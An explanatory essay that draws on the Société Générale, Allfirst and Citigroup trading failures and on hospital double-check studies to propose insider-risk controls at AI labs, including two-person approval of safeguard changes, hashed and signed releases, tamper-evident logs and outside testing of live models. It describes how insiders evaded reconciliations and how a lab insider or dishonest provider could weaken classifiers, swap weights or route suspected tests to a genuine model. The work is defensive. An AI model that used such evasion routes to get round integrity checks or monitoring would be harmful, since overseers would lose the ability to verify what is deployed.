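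Citigroup's system had "soft blocks", which were warnings a trader could dismiss, and "hard blocks", which no individual trader could dismiss. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK banks, counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 messages. The hard blocks cancelled orders worth $248 billion, whether or not anybody read the messages. The other 646 messages stopped nothing. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that gave the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

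Automatic controls later in the process suspended most of the remaining orders. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes after placing them. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million.

A hard block on the total value of a set of orders would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had only a warning. The Financial Conduct Authority says such a block also reduces the risk of deliberate abuse. An insider who means to place a harmful order will dismiss a warning.

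The same distinction applies to an AI lab's rule that somebody must review each change to a prompt. If an engineer can put a change live without the review, the rule is only a warning. It becomes a block when the software that puts changes live refuses any without a recorded approval. In May 2025, xAI's rule evidently did not stop whoever changed Grok's prompt.

A second approver might not have caught Citigroup's error, though. Someone who looked at the same −58,000,000 would probably have approved the order too. To catch the error, the approver would have had to look at one of the other fields on the screen, which showed the correct total.

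### What hospitals have found out about double checks

Much of the measured evidence on two-person checks comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a drug before a patient receives it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and judged three of them to be good. One of the three found fewer errors with double checks, another found no association, and the last measured only whether nurses followed the rule. Among all the studies that measured compliance, it ranged from 52% to 97%.

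The trials show some benefit from double-checking. In a classic one, the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medications with one checker and 2.12 with two, a fall of 29%. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the researchers doubted so small a difference mattered clinically. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated case and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a drug that required either a single or a double check. Nurses caught the wrong dose in 9% of single checks and 33% of double checks, and the wrong drug in 54% and 100%. The two groups handled different drugs, which may explain part of the gap, and even the double checks missed two thirds of the wrong doses.

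*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers a likely reason for the weak results. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required a double check. Of those checks, 92.5% were "primed", meaning one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent.

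Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between the hospital's required double checks and errors. When nurses chose to double-check without having to, the odds of an error were 29% lower, perhaps because those nurses had a particular reason to look. Compliance with the requirement was very high, but almost none of the checks were independent, so the study couldn't measure how well independent checks work. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

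Nurses have understandable reasons for this. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior one. On the children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a rule requiring two signatures had produced checks that were "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday. An engineer who approves dozens of prompt edits a week may well feel the same.

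The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* defends double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. Zhao and colleagues also want hospitals to require them only in riskier situations. That seems right for AI labs too, although labs also face people who do harm on purpose. A second signature may deter some of those people even if the signer seldom catches honest mistakes, because they can't be sure the signer won't read the request. I know of no trial that measures this effect.

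### Reviewers who miss the same things

Adding people can also make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, after the September 2001 attacks led to calls for more of them. He identified three ways this could happen. A common-mode error defeats several safeguards at once through a shared weakness. Social shirking occurs when each guard leaves the work to the others. Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the protection seems strong. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors.

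All three can occur when engineers review each other's work. Two reviewers may trust the same misleading test, or each may assume the other has read the change properly. The engineer who wrote the change may also test it less carefully because a review is coming.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad changes. If their mistakes are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of bad changes get past both. But if they learned the job on the same team and share blind spots, the second might miss 60% of what the first missed, so 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% would get past both.

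Scoring reviewers separately won't show the lab how often they miss the same bad changes. Suppose the first reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 bad changes, and the second misses 60 of those plus 40 that the first caught. Each reviewer catches 90%, but 60 bad changes get past both. To measure this overlap, the lab has to give both reviewers the same planted errors and count the ones that both miss.

A less skilled reviewer from elsewhere may therefore be the better choice. Someone who misses 40% of bad changes, but whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, would reduce the share that gets through to 4%. Reviewers should also read the change and record a view before they see the requester's explanation or each other's verdicts. Otherwise they will be primed, as the nurses were.

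### Who approves, and what they approve

Suppose a lab has ten approvers and one of them signs without reading. Colleagues usually know who signs quickly, so an insider who can choose the approver can get every bad change approved. If software assigns requests at random instead, only 10% go to the careless approver. If the other nine approvers miss 10% of the bad changes they review, 10% + (90% × 10%) = 19% of bad changes get through.

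Random assignment fails if people can withdraw and resubmit a request until they get the approver they want. If each attempt is assigned at random again, they have a 52% chance of reaching the careless approver within seven attempts. A resubmitted request should go back to the same approver, and the lab should look into repeated withdrawals.

Approvers, like the people who receive notices, should come from a different reporting line from the requester's. A close colleague may help the requester instead of acting as a check, as a trading assistant helped Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale. This remedy has a limit, because everyone in a company ultimately reports to the chief executive.

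An approval should apply to one exact change. If it applies only to a description such as "minor fix to tone", the requester can release a different change. Software can prevent this by computing a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then blocks the release of any text whose fingerprint doesn't match.

Even when an approver has read the right text, the change can have an effect that nobody approved. In January 2021, a business team at Citigroup asked its technologists to switch off some risk checks that another system already performed. A software bug caused this change to disable three other controls as well, including one against duplicate orders. That May, the system began sending an exchange orders for a single share at a rate of about 600 per second, and it had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it.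 The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that the staff monitoring the system saw nothing, because the disabled control could not trigger notifications. Before approving a change to a safeguard, an approver needs test results showing that the other safeguards still work with the change in place.

### Emergency access that expires

A lab will sometimes need to loosen a safeguard before it can find a second approver. For example, a faulty classifier might start blocking a poison-control centre in the middle of the night. The engineer on duty should be able to fix that alone, but the permission to do so should expire.

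Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5% from where it stood when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic was causing wild price swings, the desk in charge raised the threshold to 15%. This was a reasonable response to an emergency, but nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years, until after the trading error of May 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority found that the original threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the error.

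When a loosened setting expires automatically, the safeguard comes back even if everyone forgets about it. A lab might let an engineer loosen a classifier for four hours, with an immediate notice to someone in another reporting line and a review the next working day. Two people would have to approve any extension. The reviewer should check how often the same engineer or safeguard is involved. Weekly emergencies probably mean the safeguard needs adjusting, or someone finds emergency access more convenient than asking for approval.

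Letting emergency access expire doesn't undo permanent harm, so even in an emergency, one person should not be able to copy a model's weights or alter a major model's safety-training data alone.

### One person to tighten, two to loosen

One person should be able to tighten a safeguard or stop a model. Loosening the safeguard or restarting the model should take two.

This asymmetry makes sense partly because it is easier to discover that a lab has made a classifier too strict than too lax. Customers complain within hours about a classifier that is too strict, but the people who benefit from a lax one have no reason to mention it.

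The rule also keeps the number of approvals manageable. At Citigroup, a risk council had to approve any change to a limit on the size of the price quotes one system gave clients. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders had made about 985 changes in 14 months without that approval, and that they didn't know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit. A rule that covered only increases would have required about two approvals a month instead of 70, few enough for the council to consider each one properly.

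For the invented lab of 50 people, the rule might work as follows.

| What changes | One person may | Two people must agree to |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Restore the last approved text | Make any other edit |
| Classifier threshold | Block more | Block less |
| Exemption list | Remove a customer | Add a customer |
| Safety-training data | Pause the training run | Change the data for a major model |
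| Evaluation results | Add a result or a doubt | Withdraw or alter a result |
| Logs | Record more | Record less |
| A model in use | Stop it | Restart it |

It isn't always obvious whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard. The employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025 could have described the new line as protection against unreliable sources. The table therefore treats every new prompt as a loosening and allows one person acting alone only to restore an approved one. Under that rule, both of xAI's unapproved changes would have needed a second person's approval, but anyone on duty could have reversed them. The effect of an access change can be unclear too. Taking a model away from its evaluators reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but also the number who could find out what is wrong with it. Any change whose effect on a safeguard is unclear should require two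 people.

The strongest objection to the asymmetry is that it lets one angry employee shut down a model that hospitals or power companies depend on. Everyone would notice, but the harm could still be serious. For a model like that, "stop" could mean switching customers to an older version that the lab has already approved. Staff may also hesitate to tighten anything if they expect to wait days for permission to undo it, so the lab needs an approver on call.

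### What labs say they require two people for

Labs have published very little about which actions require a second person. Anthropic has such a rule for access to model weights, and xAI has promised one for Grok's prompt. No major lab appears to have published a similar rule for making a classifier less strict, exempting a customer from it, or restarting a model that somebody stopped for safety reasons.

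Delaney and colleagues also propose that labs tell regulators how much model-written code they deploy without human review, and whether AI plays a part in decisions such as approving a training run or a release. A lab should find out whether AI plays a part in its approvals before it counts its approvers, since an AI reviewer that takes instructions from the requester does not count as a second approver.

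A lab could safely publish a list of the actions that need two people, since insiders learn of the rule anyway when they try one. It could also publish how many times a year staff use emergency access, and how many of those uses a second person later judged unjustified.

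## Check records against evidence the insider cannot alter

A second approver can judge only the changes that people submit. To find unsubmitted changes, an organization has to reconcile its records with independent ones. Jérôme Kerviel evaded the reconciliations at Société Générale, a large French bank, for two and a half years. He knew when each one took place and cancelled his false entries beforehand.

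### Kerviel's three techniques

Kerviel traded turbo warrants, options that expire early if a price reaches a set barrier. His desk sold them to clients and bought matching hedges, so his net exposure should have stayed small. From 2005 he also made unauthorized bets on shares, and later on share indices, mainly Germany's DAX. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, describes three ways he hid these bets.

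The first was to enter fictitious trades that offset his real positions, so that the bank's systems showed little net exposure. The inspectors found 947 of these. In about 740, the field for the other party contained a placeholder such as "pending" or was blank. Staff had good reasons to use placeholders, for example when the bank had not yet registered a new client. The front office system included such trades in its risk calculations, but they never reached the back office or the accounts. If Kerviel had not already cancelled them, he did so when the middle office asked why the two systems differed.

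Another 200 or so named a company inside the Société Générale group, nearly always the subsidiary ClickOptions. The bank did not confirm internal trades and reconciled its books with the subsidiary's only once a month.

Kerviel also gave many fictitious trades a distant start date. Following market practice, the bank asked the other party to confirm such a trade only about five days before it started. If a trade was due to start in 30 days, he had about 25 days to cancel it and enter a new one.

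The second technique hid gains he had already made. A trader with his small official positions could not have explained a profit of tens of millions of euros, so he needed false losses. On 1 March 2007, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld, a solar energy company, at €63 each and a sale of the same number at €53:

2,266,500 × (€53 − €63) = −€22.7 million

The purchase and the sale cancelled out, leaving a false loss and no position for the risk system to measure. The inspectors counted 115 such transactions. Kerviel mostly used the same placeholders, subsidiary and distant dates as before, so he had just as long to cancel the transactions. Comparing the two SolarWorld prices with that day's market price would have shown that at least one was wrong.

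The results of his main portfolio in early 2007 show how closely he fitted the false figures to the real ones.

| Month | Real result | Result of fictitious trades | Result the bank saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −€15.7 million | +€16.3 million | +€0.6 million |
| February | +€45.0 million | −€44.0 million | +€1.0 million |
| March | −€27.8 million | +€29.3 million | +€1.4 million |

Rounding explains the small discrepancy in March. About half of February's fictitious result was a false loss on SolarWorld shares. In March, when he needed a gain, a false one of almost exactly the same size appeared.

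The third technique used provisions, which adjust the front office system's valuation of a portfolio to correct for flaws in the bank's pricing models. The bank intended only trading assistants to enter them, but the software let traders enter them too. Most provisions were in the tens or hundreds of thousands of euros. The inspectors found at least nine false ones from Kerviel, ranging from €63 million to almost €1.5 billion. The bank reviewed provisions only at the end of the month, and six of the nine lasted three days or less.

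Kerviel needed no special access for any of this. Sawyer's *SG moves on from Kerviel* reported in spring 2008 that he had apparently used colleagues' passwords to get into the bank's systems, but the inspectors found no sign that he had used anyone's login without the owner's knowledge.

### The people who should have noticed

Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank had no replacement until April. In the meantime, the desk's most senior trader approved most of the monthly results without really checking them. In March, Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading account. His hidden position in DAX futures grew from about €850 million on 24 January to €5.6 billion at the end of March.

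The new manager had never run a trading desk. He compared the desk's net position with its limit of €125 million, and Société Générale judged that he did this satisfactorily. But the net position included the trades Kerviel had invented. The manager did not use a tool that explained each trader's profits or a database of the day's trades. The inspectors concluded that checking them would have exposed the fraud.

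A trading assistant in the operations division entered trades for Kerviel and was also the first person responsible for checking them. The assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, and seven provisions of more than €50 million were entered under the assistant's login. On 31 December 2007, the assistant sent Kerviel an email with €1,464,129,513 in the subject line. The inspectors later calculated that his hidden profit on that date was €1,487 million. They argued that nobody could have arrived at the assistant's figure without knowing about the fictitious trades.

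This is evidence of collusion, but not proof. The inspectors could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. Either way, the check was no longer independent. When the middle office asked about a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant got an explanation from Kerviel and passed it on unchanged, so the middle office received the trader's own account from a department that was supposed to be separate from him.

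By the end of June 2007, Kerviel had bet €28 billion on a fall in share indices. He closed that position in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October and closed it too, finishing the year with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet €49 billion, 392 times his desk's limit, on a rise. The bank discovered the position that weekend and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. The earlier profit reduced the bank's net loss to €4.9 billion.

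### Missing controls and unread bills

The staff who checked trades mostly followed the bank's procedures, and they raised 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades. But the bank had no controls on cancelled or modified trades, distant start dates, placeholder counterparties, large nominal positions or provisions made during the month. The inspectors believed that such controls would probably have exposed him.

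Jean-Pierre Mustier, who ran the investment bank, told Sawyer it was filling the gaps by reconciling internal trades daily and measuring gross positions as well as net ones, so that an invented hedge would make a position look bigger instead of making it disappear. Staff could cancel thousands of trades in a day for ordinary reasons, so the bank could not check every cancellation and planned to use filters to pick out suspicious patterns. Mustier thought the improvements might cost €50 million, about 1% of the loss.

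The bank already had some evidence that Kerviel could not alter. Exchanges require a deposit on futures, and the deposits on his futures were real. From April 2007, his main trading account generated an average of a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division owed its broker in Frankfurt. In early November the share reached 60%. In the first 18 days of January 2008, the bank had to add more than €500 million in cash to these deposits five times, compared with once in all of 2007.

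The broker's daily statement listed each account separately, including one that was Kerviel's alone. But the staff who received it were responsible for covering the total and did not know whose account it was. A monthly breakdown of the cost went to an executive five levels above Kerviel, not to the two managers closest to him, who were more likely to see that the amount made no sense.

Other outside evidence was harder to trace to Kerviel, because the bank paid the daily gains and losses on everyone's futures as one sum. Even inspectors who knew what they were looking for could not find his trades in the payments made before mid-January 2008. Independent evidence has to be detailed enough to identify a person, and it has to reach somebody who knows what that person should be doing.

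### Allfirst's checkers got their evidence from the trader

John Rusnak traded currencies for Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. He began losing money on the Japanese yen around 1997. *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group, 2002) explains how he used fake options to hide the losses.

Rusnak entered the options in pairs. He pretended to sell one option to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore and to buy another from the same bank for the same fee, so no cash changed hands. The option he had "sold" expired that day, and the one he had "bought" expired about a month later. If each fee was $10 million, the next morning Allfirst's books would show a $10 million asset and nothing owed in return. Options with such different expiry dates should never have had the same price, but Allfirst had no report that listed the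 one-day options, and nobody looked at them.

Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade with the other party. At first Rusnak forged the confirmations. Later he apparently persuaded a back office employee that his paired trades didn't need confirming because they involved no net payment. Confirming them would have meant phoning Asia in the middle of the night.

The risk controllers valued Rusnak's positions with prices from Reuters, an independent source. But the prices passed through his own computer first, because he claimed he needed them to monitor his limits. In July 2000, a risk analyst wrote in her notes that this was "a failed procedure" and that traders could manipulate the rates. She learned that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate feed. In 2001, she and her successor obtained the spreadsheet and found that the yen and euro prices did not come from Reuters.

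Allfirst took until October 2001 to correct this, and it did not investigate whether Rusnak had already falsified prices. The auditors were reassured because his prices matched independent ones when Allfirst made the correction. He had falsified earlier prices, but he seems to have stopped in April, around the time the analysts asked for the spreadsheet.

An employee used another spreadsheet, which took data from Rusnak's computer, to calculate how much Rusnak might lose in a bad period. The calculation included trades Rusnak claimed to have made late in the day, which reduced his apparent risk. Checking those trades against the next day's records would have shown that they did not exist. Rusnak used this trick on 52 of the 58 days that investigators sampled.

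In August 2000, internal auditors sampled 25 transactions to check that staff had confirmed them properly. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were bogus, so the auditors had roughly an even chance of picking a bogus one. If they had sampled two options, the chance of finding at least one bogus option would have been about 75%. If they had sampled five, it would have been more than 95%.

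In January 2002, a supervisor found that 12 options had no confirmations and ordered the employee to phone the banks in Asia that night. The banks either had no record of the options or did not trade such options. Rusnak then produced 12 written confirmations with counterfeit logos, which he kept in a computer file called "fake docs". By then Allfirst had lost $691 million, more than half of it since the end of 2000.

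### Follow each input back to its source

A check is not independent if the insider can alter its inputs. Kerviel's manager compared the right figure with the right limit, but Kerviel could enter part of that figure himself. At Allfirst, the prices were independent when they left Reuters but not when they reached the risk controllers.

A lab can test its checks by tracing each input to its source and asking who could alter it along the way. Suppose a safety committee reads evaluation results from a dashboard maintained by the team that trained the model. However independent its members are, the committee, like Allfirst's risk controllers, relies on data that the people it is checking could alter. If a lab learns that an input could have been altered, it should re-examine old results as well as correct the process, which Allfirst never did.

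### A weakened safeguard sends no bill

Hidden trades eventually require cash. Leeson, Kerviel and Rusnak had each made real contracts with outsiders who wanted to be paid, so their frauds could not last forever. Leeson had to ask London for money, and Kerviel's bank had to pay larger and larger deposits. Rusnak ran short in 2001 and sold five genuine options for $300 million, which left Allfirst with large debts that he also had to hide.

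When an engineer quietly makes a classifier less strict, nobody is owed anything as a result. The users who benefit have no reason to complain, and anyone they later harm is unlikely to learn that a setting at an AI lab played a part. Some changes are obvious to the public, such as the one that made Grok bring up South Africa unprompted, but a change that affects only answers about dangerous viruses could go unnoticed for years.

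The comparison with banks also weakens because a safeguard is harder than a trade to verify from outside. A bank can establish that a trade is fictitious with one phone call to the other party, who either made the trade or did not. Whether a safeguard is still adequate is a matter of degree, so no outside party can confirm it as simply. A lab therefore has to create outside evidence deliberately, and each kind can show only part of whether the safeguard is adequate.

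### Hashes and signed releases

A lab can first check that the model it runs is the one it tested. The fingerprint that ties an approval to an exact prompt, called a cryptographic hash, also works on model weights. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

The evaluators would compute a hash of the model's weights before testing them and store it where the training and product teams cannot change it. Whenever a server loaded the model, it would compute the hash again and would not start unless the two hashes matched. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that does the loading check, comparing the downloaded weights with fixed hashes before it loads them.

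A matching hash shows that the two files are identical, but it protects against an insider only if that person cannot replace the stored hash along with the weights. *Caleta* (2026), which presents a tool for running models locally, likewise states that the comparison's security depends on how the user obtained the expected hash.

A mismatch shows that the weights changed, but not whether the change was harmful. The hashes would differ whether an engineer had compressed the model to make it cheaper to run or removed its safety training, so somebody would have to test the new version to find out which had happened.

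Matching weights do not show that a model's behaviour is unchanged, because weights are only part of what determines it. Dhekne (2026) points out in *Modelstamp* that a model file can stay identical while the software around it changes. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) is about providers who steer a model's answers as it produces them, without changing the weights. The lab should therefore hash everything that shapes an answer, including the system prompt, the classifier, its threshold and the exemption list.

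It can then approve all of these together as a signed release. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If servers accept only a release that both the product team and the evaluators have signed, neither team can substitute another version alone. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend signing saved versions of a model at every stage of development to guard against an attacker swapping the real weights for a compromised set. A signature proves that somebody used the key to approve that exact release, but not that they read the test results first.

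Signatures also cannot show that the model was sound when the evaluators signed it. If someone tampered with the training data, the evaluators may in good faith test and sign a model with a hidden behaviour. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that outsiders can't check by repeating the training, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. *AIBoMGen* (2026) partly addresses this with a training platform that creates signed records of the data, settings and resulting model while an engineer's job runs. An auditor can then confirm which data was used, but still has to judge whether it was good.

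The lab must also trust whoever administers the servers that compare the hashes. Secure hardware can reduce the trust required by measuring the software that starts on it and signing a statement of what is running, which is called remote attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) considered this a feasible way to prove that a lab had deployed the model it had evaluated, but put it one to four years away. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that signs a model's hash, system prompt, input and output together.

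Anthropic seems to have gone furthest among the major labs. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), it wanted to protect itself against attackers who modify a model after training. By the end of September 2026, it had a prototype that checks whether its production systems' answers come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the company now signs all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic has found one extremely rare and harmless fault through these signatures.

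That fault is modest evidence that the system detects problems. But only Anthropic operates the check, and the company has not identified in its updates who can change the weights that count as correct. No other major lab appears to have announced a similar check on its production models.

### Logs that somebody else holds

Hashes can also reveal that someone has rewritten a log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an insider alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and the insider has to recompute the hash stored in every later entry to repair the chain.

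An administrator with full control of the log could do that in seconds. The lab can prevent this by sending the latest hash to another organization at regular intervals. Once an outsider holds the hash of entry 100, nobody can alter the first 100 entries without creating a mismatch. If the lab sends a hash every hour, an insider has less than an hour to rewrite an entry undetected, whereas Kerviel sometimes had weeks.

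The outside organization needs only a hash of the log, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. This should make outside custody easier for labs to accept, because they could keep the log confidential even though they could no longer change past entries without detection.

A tamper-evident log shows that nobody has changed an entry since the lab last sent a hash outside. It does not show that the entry was true or that the insider recorded everything. To check that, the lab has to compare the log with a source the insider cannot alter. If the log records 12 changes to the system prompt in a month, but the servers loaded 13 new prompts, somebody made a change outside the normal process.

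Anthropic plans to have centralized records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027. It wants AI to search them for signs of misconduct by employees or models. This would address a weakness at Société Générale, where each department saw only some of Kerviel's odd trades. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, developers have controls that restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. A log can help restrict these people only if a copy of it, or at least of its hashes, is stored where they cannot alter it.

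*The Invisible Editorial Layer* also proposes signed, tamper-evident logs of changes to how a model is run, and independent auditors to judge whether those changes fit the developer's stated policy. No major lab appears to have announced that an outside body holds such a log or its hashes.

### Published prompts and principles

When a lab publishes a model's prompt, anyone can compare it with how the model behaves. But a published prompt shows only what the company claims to be running, and the prompts xAI published for Grok did not always match the ones in use. A published prompt is stronger evidence if the servers automatically publish the text they load, together with its hash.

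Anthropic publishes Claude's Constitution, the principles it trains its models to follow. It has promised to update the public text within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer version, so outsiders could spend up to 90 days comparing a model with an outdated version. The published text also does not show whether the training worked.

For a time, Anthropic also reviewed a sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the Constitution. In October 2026, it announced that the review had found nothing its existing processes had missed and that it no longer ran it routinely. This is some reassurance about widespread conflicts but much weaker evidence about deliberate tampering, since an insider might need to plant only a few examples, which a sample could easily miss.

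### Tests of the live model

An outside tester can send requests to the model that customers use and see whether its behaviour has changed. The results don't pass through the lab's logs or depend on its administrators.

Suppose a tester sends the same 500 dangerous requests every month from an ordinary customer account, and the model normally answers 10 of them. The number would usually vary between 4 and 16 by chance. If the model answers 25 one month, something has almost certainly changed. But if someone weakened a safeguard on one narrow subject, the model might answer only two or three more requests than normal, and the tester could not tell that increase from chance.

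Researchers have developed more sensitive tests to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly use a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that uses only the text of the answers. The test was tried on 143,955 responses from 26 honest services that offered two openly available models, and from services with substitutes. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised a false alarm on the honest services no more than 6.9% of the time.

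At that rate, a weekly test could raise three or four false alarms a year, few enough for an organization to investigate. If a single test misses a substitution 31% of the time, two independent tests would both miss it about 10% of the time. But these tests only detect that a model is different, which doesn't necessarily make it less safe. They also require a trustworthy copy of the original for comparison. Anyone can get one for an openly available model, but outsiders testing a secret model would need the lab's help or a copy held by a trusted body.

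The provider may also cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize test questions or mix answers from two models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that the provider could send requests it suspects are tests to the genuine model. Testers should therefore keep their questions secret, make them look like ordinary traffic and use accounts that the provider can't identify as theirs.

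A live test can show that behaviour has changed but not what caused it. Hashes help narrow down the cause by showing which files changed, though they can't show whether those changes affected behaviour. If the test results shift while every hash still matches, the cause is probably something the lab forgot to hash.

Anthropic has committed to embed independent evaluators and give them deeper access to its models and internal information. No major lab appears to have arranged for an outside body to test its live models regularly and publish how they compare with the versions evaluated before release.

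### Two records for every safeguard

The invented lab of 50 people could reconcile its six safeguards like this.

| Safeguard | The lab's record | Evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hash of the approved text | Hash of the text the servers have loaded |
| Classifier threshold | The approved setting | How many of a fixed set of requests get through from an outside account |
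| Exemption list | Approved customers | Customers whose requests actually skipped the classifier |
| Safety-training data | Hash of the data that a second person reviewed | Hash that the training platform signed when the run began |
| Evaluation results | The results that supported the release | A few tests, chosen at random, that an outside body repeats |
| Logs | Hash of an earlier entry, computed again from the log | Hash of that entry that an outside company already holds |

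The lab needs internal evidence as well as outside tests, because an outside tester who isn't on the exemption list will never see its effects. If the lab has approved exemptions for 14 customers but its traffic records show that 15 skipped the classifier, someone has to explain the discrepancy.

Several of these comparisons still rely on machines that the four administrators control. Secure hardware would reduce that dependence. Until the lab has it, the outside tests are especially valuable, because an administrator can't change the answers a tester has already received.

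The lab also has to avoid Société Générale's mistake of checking on predictable dates. If it reconciles on the last day of each month, someone can loosen the threshold on the 3rd and restore it on the 20th without causing a mismatch. Comparing hashes costs almost nothing, so computers can do it every few minutes and leave an insider no long gap to exploit. Outside tests cost more, so the tester should run them on randomly chosen days. If each day has a one in ten chance of a test, a change that lasts 30 days has only a 4% chance of avoiding every test (0.9³⁰), but one that lasts three days has a 73% chance (0.9³).

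## Follow alerts until independent evidence settles them

A mismatch between two records is useful only if somebody finds out what caused it. Between June 2006 and January 2008, staff at Société Générale noticed something wrong with Jérôme Kerviel's trades 74 times. They usually accepted an explanation or a correction and moved on, and only one of the alerts led to the discovery of the fraud.

### Seventy-four alerts

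Société Générale's inspectors counted as an alert any email exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's transactions. They linked 39 alerts directly to the fraud and believed that following these up could have exposed it. Another 25 had an indirect link, because they concerned many trades of which only a few were fraudulent. The other ten had no established link. (Earlier press accounts give other totals. The inspectors revised their list after an interim report in February 2008 and dropped at least one alert.)

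| What staff were checking | Alerts | Directly linked to the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk against the limits | 25 | 2 |
| Front office figures against the accounts | 13 | 12 |
| Front office trades against back office trades | 10 | 9 |
| Large movements in account balances | 7 | 0 |
| New entries in the trading system | 6 | 3 |
| Trades with other companies in the group | 5 | 5 |
| Settlement and delivery | 3 | 3 |
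| Four other checks | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 74 | 39 |

The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow procedure. The procedures required staff to get a discrepancy explained or corrected, but not to verify Kerviel's answer or tell a superior, and they rarely did either on their own initiative. Kerviel could often satisfy staff by cancelling or changing the trade, which removed the discrepancy.

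The accountants who reconciled trades within the group found a gap of €7 million with the subsidiary ClickOptions in January 2007, and another of the same size in April. They found a gap of €242 million in May and two more in June, of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. Each time they asked the operations division, as they were supposed to, and heard that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty. They didn't tell their superiors about the €7 million gaps or even the €1.1 billion one.

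Staff who monitored market risk raised ten alerts in August 2007 alone. They attributed the anomalies to recurring problems recording trades in the bank's computers, notified Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figures returned to normal. The computer problems were apparently common enough to make this explanation plausible. If a control often raises false alarms for the same reason, its users will learn to attribute real alarms to it too.

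One alert came from Kerviel himself, who asked in December 2007 why his brokers' commissions were so high, at €1.2 million. The operations staff were surprised too, but their job was to check that the fees matched the brokers' invoices. The fees did match, at least in part because he really had made an enormous number of trades.

The inspectors thought Kerviel had varied his fictitious trades partly to avoid dealing with the same people too often. Still, one middle office employee raised seven of the ten alerts about differences between front and back office trades, six of them about fictitious trades. That pattern was visible without combining data from across the bank, but the procedure treated each discrepancy as a separate task.

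Telling a superior might not have been enough. In April and May 2007, the middle office told two of Kerviel's more senior managers about accounting anomalies that he had explained incoherently, and neither manager reacted.

The total of 74 alerts makes the staff look worse than they probably were. The alerts reached many different people over 19 months, during which the division's trading volumes doubled and the middle office was understaffed. How suspicious the total should have looked also depends on how many alerts an honest trader produced. But staff didn't need that comparison to judge the gaps with ClickOptions, because a discrepancy of €1.1 billion warrants an independent explanation whoever the trader is.

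### Two letters from Eurex

In November 2007, the derivatives exchange Eurex sent Société Générale two letters asking about Kerviel's trading. One question mentioned that he had bought 6,000 DAX futures in two hours, though Eurex did not ask about his overall volumes. Those contracts were worth nearly €1.2 billion, almost ten times his desk's limit for its net position.

The bank's compliance staff got explanations from Kerviel and sent them to his direct manager to verify. The manager did not react to the size of the purchase, and nobody else above Kerviel knew about the letters. Kerviel's explanations did not fully answer Eurex's questions, and they contradicted Eurex about the direction of his positions, which Eurex had got wrong. In a second reply on 10 December, the bank offered Eurex a conference call, but Eurex never took up the offer.

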